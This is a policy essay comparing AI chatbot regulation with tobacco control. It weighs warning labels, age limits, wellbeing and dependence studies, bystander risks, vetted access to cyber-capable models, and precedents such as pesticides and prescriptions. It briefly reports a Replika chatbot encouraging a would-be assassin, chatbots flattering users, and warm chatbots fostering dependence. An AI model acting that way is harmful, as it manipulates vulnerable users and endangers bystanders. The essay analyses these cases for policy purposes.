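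Bommasani, Singer and colleagues use tobacco to argue for openness in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested and which mainly covers the most capable AI models. They note that cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies told the public that the question was unsettled. The companies also fought stronger state warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack, and a weaker federal law then overrode the states.

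The remedies Bommasani and colleagues propose include published safety information, independent testing and protection for whistleblowers. This is the best-supported use of the tobacco record, because it assumes only that companies have private knowledge and a reason to hide it. They add that AI companies may not share the tobacco companies' motives. But Meta's abandoned 2019 study of people who gave up Facebook suggests that a technology company can also lose interest in research when the results are unwelcome.

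New Jersey banned tobacco sales to children in 1883, long before the federal warning label appeared in 1966. The report by Bommasani and colleagues mistakenly dates the first regulation of the tobacco industry to 1966, which makes a label look like the natural first step.

*AI needs a warning label before it's too late*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, a conservative magazine, calls for a prominent warning on every AI product. The warning would cover confident falsehoods, scams, deepfakes and the danger that a chatbot will help with a harmful request. The main argument is that Americans should be warned before the harm happens, as they were not with cigarettes or opioids. The proposal is reasonable, since a warning costs little and the small line under ChatGPT's text box says only that it "can make mistakes".

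The commentary's history is less reliable. Congress required the first warning label on cigarette packs in 1965, and the label later helped the companies defend themselves against lawsuits. The commentary instead credits lawsuits with forcing the warnings onto packs. The Washington Examiner also calls for a single national standard. A mild standard that overrode state law would repeat the bargain the cigarette companies won.

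### The case against it

ITIF argues that all tobacco products are harmful because they contain the same dangerous compounds, while chatbots differ from one another. A law that treats a homework helper and a simulated girlfriend alike will restrict something harmless, miss something harmful, or both. This is a good objection to banning all chatbots for minors, but a weaker one to rules on particular features, which apply only to the chatbots that have them.

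In *The case for treating adults as adults*, the free-speech group FIRE objects to lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for adults' delusions and distress. Courts have long refused to hold musicians or broadcasters liable for the psychological effects of their work on people who chose to listen. FIRE argues that liability would force chatbot companies to treat every adult as if on suicide watch, and that people could no longer discuss painful subjects freely.

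Cigarette sales raise no such free-speech problem, but FIRE's comparison with musicians is imperfect. A song is the same for everyone who hears it, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one person and may have been discussing that person's despair for weeks. FIRE's argument is also about adults, and it affects age limits mainly because a company has to check adults' ages to identify minors.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would leave most decisions to parents because they know their own child better than a legislature does. Families disagree about how a chatbot should answer a child's questions about religion or sexuality, and the same answer can help one child and hurt another. Advice on how many calories to eat, for example, might be useful to a teenager who wants healthier habits and dangerous to one recovering from an eating disorder.

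But parents can act only on what they know. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that most young Americans who asked a chatbot for mental health advice told no one about it. Parental controls would therefore give the least protection to secretive children.

FIRE and Cato recall earlier panics over new media, such as the complaints that followed Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. These examples show that the public can be wrong about a new danger, but not that it is wrong about AI. In the 1890s, one anti-cigarette writer predicted that boys who smoked would move on to morphine. That was a panic too, but cigarettes turned out to be deadly for other reasons.

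### How much harm studies have found

The best experiment so far is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open-weight model to make five versions, ranging from a formal, distant one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

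After a month, people who used the warm versions had the same emotional health, on average, as people who used the cold ones. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so any average effect was very small. But the study compared two kinds of chatbot, and people used them for only a few minutes a day, much less than a teenager who talks to a companion every night.

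Participants assigned to discuss their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those assigned to discuss politics. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the conversations may simply have failed to help. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or many.

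*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent the most time on it ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked longer. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

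A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were heavily involved with their chatbots at the start tended to stay involved, and those who stayed involved reported lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between involvement and lower wellbeing.

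The effect was tiny. Someone whose involvement was one standard deviation above average at the start would score 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later because of continued use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take part in the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did. The same survey also measured both time with other people and wellbeing, so unhappiness could have come first and made people withdraw.

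The evidence on cigarettes was much stronger. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society in which smokers had a 52 percent higher death rate than nonsmokers. That study was also observational, but a difference that large is hard to explain by other differences between smokers and nonsmokers.

Other experiments have found no harm, or some benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each chatbot session than before it, though the relief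 shrank slightly over a week of daily use. Immediate relief is weak evidence of lasting benefit, however, because a cigarette also relieves a smoker for a while.

Hardly any of this research concerns minors, the group the new laws protect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes one study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. If that holds elsewhere, heavy use may more often be a sign that a teenager is struggling than the cause.

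Researchers disagree on how many teenagers seek mental health help from chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of American teens and preteens use chatbots, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), and most say they turn to them for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. McBain and colleagues found that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice grew by almost half in a year, to nearly a fifth. But Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that only 2.7 percent of more than 24,000 secondary school students surveyed in England had done so, and nearly all of them were also getting help elsewhere. The surveys covered different countries and age groups, and a student who asks a chatbot about a bad day may not call it mental health support.

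### Why a small average can hide a serious harm

Trials like these can't detect rare but severe harms. Suppose that regular chatbot use caused one extra suicide a year for every 100,000 users. A four-week trial with 2,000 participants would almost certainly record no extra suicides. More than a billion people use this kind of AI, according to estimates cited in *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), so this hypothetical rate would mean more than 10,000 extra suicides a year. Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports that some users told researchers a companion chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The review calls for studies that follow young users over time. Until researchers do those studies, nobody can say whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

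Smoking shortens the life of the average smoker, so keeping almost any teenager from starting does some good. But if chatbots are harmless to most users and dangerous to a few, an age limit would restrict many teenagers to protect a small number, and it would not protect vulnerable adults such as Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that companies should respond to what is happening in a conversation, whatever group the user belongs to. A healthy adult can become vulnerable after a divorce or a diagnosis, and recover later. A chatbot could become more cautious when someone starts to treat it as their only friend, and less cautious once the crisis has passed.

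Xu and colleagues still make an exception for minors. A chatbot may shape what a 13-year-old expects from a friend before the child can question it, and nothing in the conversation will look wrong, so age is the only warning sign. This is a stronger argument for an age limit than any in the wellbeing studies, but it rests on a theory of child development that nobody has yet tested with chatbots.

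### Dependence

Smokers often want a cigarette without much enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues found signs of something similar in chatbot users. At first, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to four points. Yet people became sadder each week about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions. Those who had used a warm version were also keener to have an AI companion in the future.

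The researchers classed 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependence because they enjoyed the chatbot less over time but missed it more. Chance alone could produce that figure. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their enjoyment and attachment each rose or fell. If both measures had only fluctuated at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in each group.

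The difference between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed their feelings, as users of companion apps do, it was one more for every 11.

Other findings suggest that companion chatbots have a weaker hold on users than nicotine does. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about a quarter of the people who answered the second survey (108 of 439) had stopped using Character.AI, though some may have switched to another chatbot. By contrast, far more smokers in the picture-warning trial tried to quit than went even a week without cigarettes.

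ITIF says that "addiction" is not a medically accurate term for chatbot use. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who are much more worried about the risk, confirm that as of 2026 neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists addiction to AI as a disorder. But official recognition can come late, so its absence doesn't settle whether chatbots can be addictive. American cigarette packs had carried warnings for 22 years when the Surgeon General recommended one about addiction.

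If some users are dependent on AI, a warning label is the wrong tool for them. Chalkidis and Søgaard compare on-screen suggestions to take a break with the disclaimers on tobacco and alcohol, which they think inform the public but do little for people who are addicted. They would instead have the chatbot shut down after a set time. The technology exists, since companies already cut off free-plan users who reach a limit, but a determined user could open another account.

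### Benefits and safe use

A 15-year-old loses almost nothing of value by being kept from cigarettes, but losing access to a chatbot may mean losing a tutor or the only source of advice available at two in the morning. ITIF notes that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and that cost or stigma also keeps people from getting treatment.

A shortage of therapists doesn't show that chatbots can replace them. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* separates chatbots that deliver a structured treatment from those that keep people company. Treatment chatbots have more support from randomized trials than companion chatbots do, and the trials suggest that they can relieve symptoms in the short term. The review describes dependence and the loss of human contact as documented in some groups but "not yet quantified as population-level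 causal effects". A teenager in a town with no therapist might benefit from a treatment chatbot, but is more likely to have a companion chatbot.

Some chatbots are clearly safer than others, such as the wellness app that let its users say goodbye. Regulators may therefore be able to steer young people towards a safer version, an option that tobacco regulators never really had. But official test figures for low-tar cigarettes could mislead smokers, and a "safe for teens" badge on a chatbot could mislead parents in the same way unless someone outside the company tests how teenagers actually use the chatbot. Branch suggests third-party certification, like the mark that Underwriters Laboratories puts on electrical goods.

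### A product that keeps changing

The cigarettes on sale in 1964 were similar enough to those of 1950 that the early cancer studies still applied, but chatbots change much faster. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used a model from 2024. Both models are now far behind the leading systems.

Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior, on a scale of one to ten. The ratings rose by almost a point a year. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their experiment. By the time a legislature has a thorough study of one generation of chatbots, teenagers will be using newer chatbots. This is a serious problem for any plan to start with labels and add limits once researchers have the evidence.

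AI products are also easier to fix because they change quickly. A chatbot company can make its product less clingy with an update, whereas a cigarette maker can't remove the smoke. In the experiment, people found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones and liked them more as the weeks went by, so users might lose little from such a change.

Bommasani and colleagues give seat belts as an example of this kind of rule. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968. Belts made driving safer without making cars less useful. Even so, 65 percent of Americans in a 1984 poll still opposed laws that would require them to buckle up.

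However, carmakers didn't lose customers by adding seat belts, while a chatbot company may lose revenue if its users leave sooner. ITIF cites research showing that people prefer chatbots that flatter them, even when the advice is bad, and concludes that companies should be free to offer what users want. The same finding can support limiting that freedom, because people may prefer a product that harms them, as smokers prefer cigarettes with nicotine. Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions exaggerate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

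### Harm to other people

Smoking also harms people who don't smoke. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke can cause lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers. Warning labels and age limits don't protect a waiter in a smoky bar, because the waiter doesn't see the warning on a customer's pack and the customer is old enough to buy cigarettes. The American warning about fetal injury concerns someone other than the smoker, but it protects the fetus only if the pregnant woman reads it and stops smoking.

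States and cities responded with smoke-free laws, which limit where people may smoke. Minnesota restricted smoking in most indoor public places in 1975, 11 years before the Surgeon General's conclusion, and Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights starting in 1988. These laws work even on smokers who don't care about the danger, because an employer or a flight attendant can tell them to stop.

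Many of the worst risks from AI fall on bystanders too. The Washington Examiner describes scammers who clone a child's voice to convince parents of a kidnapping. The parents may never have used an AI product, so they would not have seen a warning label on one. Companion chatbots can also endanger people who don't use them. Branch recounts how a Replika chatbot encouraged a 21-year-old man before he broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen. An age limit of 18 would not have stopped him.

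Accidents can spread as widely as attacks. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It kept copying itself, and Morris couldn't stop it. Within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of those computers, as Bommasani and colleagues recount. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by itself, could cause a similar accident while following an ordinary instruction. A warning might persuade its user to give it fewer permissions, but the owners of other computers would still depend on that user's judgment.

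Bommasani and colleagues note that people can greatly reduce their risk from tobacco by not smoking, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. A patient can't avoid a cyberattack on the hospital the way a diner can leave a smoky restaurant. The nearest equivalent to a smoke-free law would limit where an AI agent may act and make somebody responsible for enforcing the limit. For instance, it could keep agents out of hospital networks unless the hospital has agreed.

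### Vetted access for adults

AI companies have begun to choose which adults can use their models' most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did when it first offered GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic does for most cybersecurity work. An adult with valid proof of age and identity can still be refused.

A user's purpose is much harder to verify than a buyer's age. An identity card shows a birth date, but an attacker and a defender may both ask for help finding flaws in the same software. Vetting also has to be far more accurate than a shop clerk's age check. If 100 attackers applied and each had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker could also steal the account of a customer who had passed.

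For these reasons a company can't rely on the first check alone. When it runs the model on its own servers, it can keep watching for misuse and close an account, whereas a shop has no control over a pack once the customer leaves. But strict vetting may turn away people who defend computer systems. The only technician at a small hospital may find it harder to prove professional standing than a large security firm would, although the hospital needs the help more.

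### Closer precedents than tobacco

The table compares tobacco sales with three other ways of controlling a dangerous product. The last column gives the use of AI that each fits best.

| Precedent | What someone checks | Whom it mainly protects | Closest use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco sales | The buyer's age | The buyer | Companion features for minors |
| Prescription drugs | Whether the drug suits the patient | The patient | Chatbots that offer mental health treatment |
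| Restricted pesticides | The user's training | Workers, neighbors and wildlife | Models that can find software flaws |
| Smoke-free laws | Where people smoke | Bystanders | Agents that act on other people's systems |

The Washington Examiner models its proposed label on prescription drugs, whose most serious risks appear in a black box on the packaging information. By the time a patient sees that warning, the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the drug and a doctor has prescribed it. A policy that followed this precedent would control access first and then add the label, the reverse of the label-first sequence.

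Prescription rules fit best where a chatbot does a therapist's job. According to ITIF, which praises the law, Utah requires licensed therapists to take part in developing mental health chatbots, and tests must show that the chatbot is no riskier for a user than therapy with a person. Prescription rules fit a cybersecurity model badly because a doctor considers whether a drug will do the patient more good than harm, while a hacking tool endangers people other than its user.

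Pesticides are a better comparison than tobacco for a dangerous AI model. They are useful and poisonous, and they can drift onto a neighbor's land. American regulators study a pesticide's effects on people and the environment, reconsider it as knowledge improves and allow exceptions in emergencies. Bommasani and colleagues cite this system as a success that has protected the public without crippling farms. For the most hazardous products, federal law also limits sales to certified applicators. Regulators thus judge the product and the user separately, and a sensible system for dangerous AI models would do the same.

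The comparison with pesticides is imperfect because a drum of pesticide runs out, while anyone who obtains a model's trained parameters can copy them forever. Pesticide certification also follows public rules that apply to every seller, whereas Anthropic sets the conditions for its own program, and a customer it refuses may find a less strict competitor. Moses discusses a proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Licensing Agency, modeled on British health regulators. Such an agency could set the same conditions for every company and hear appeals from people who were wrongly refused.
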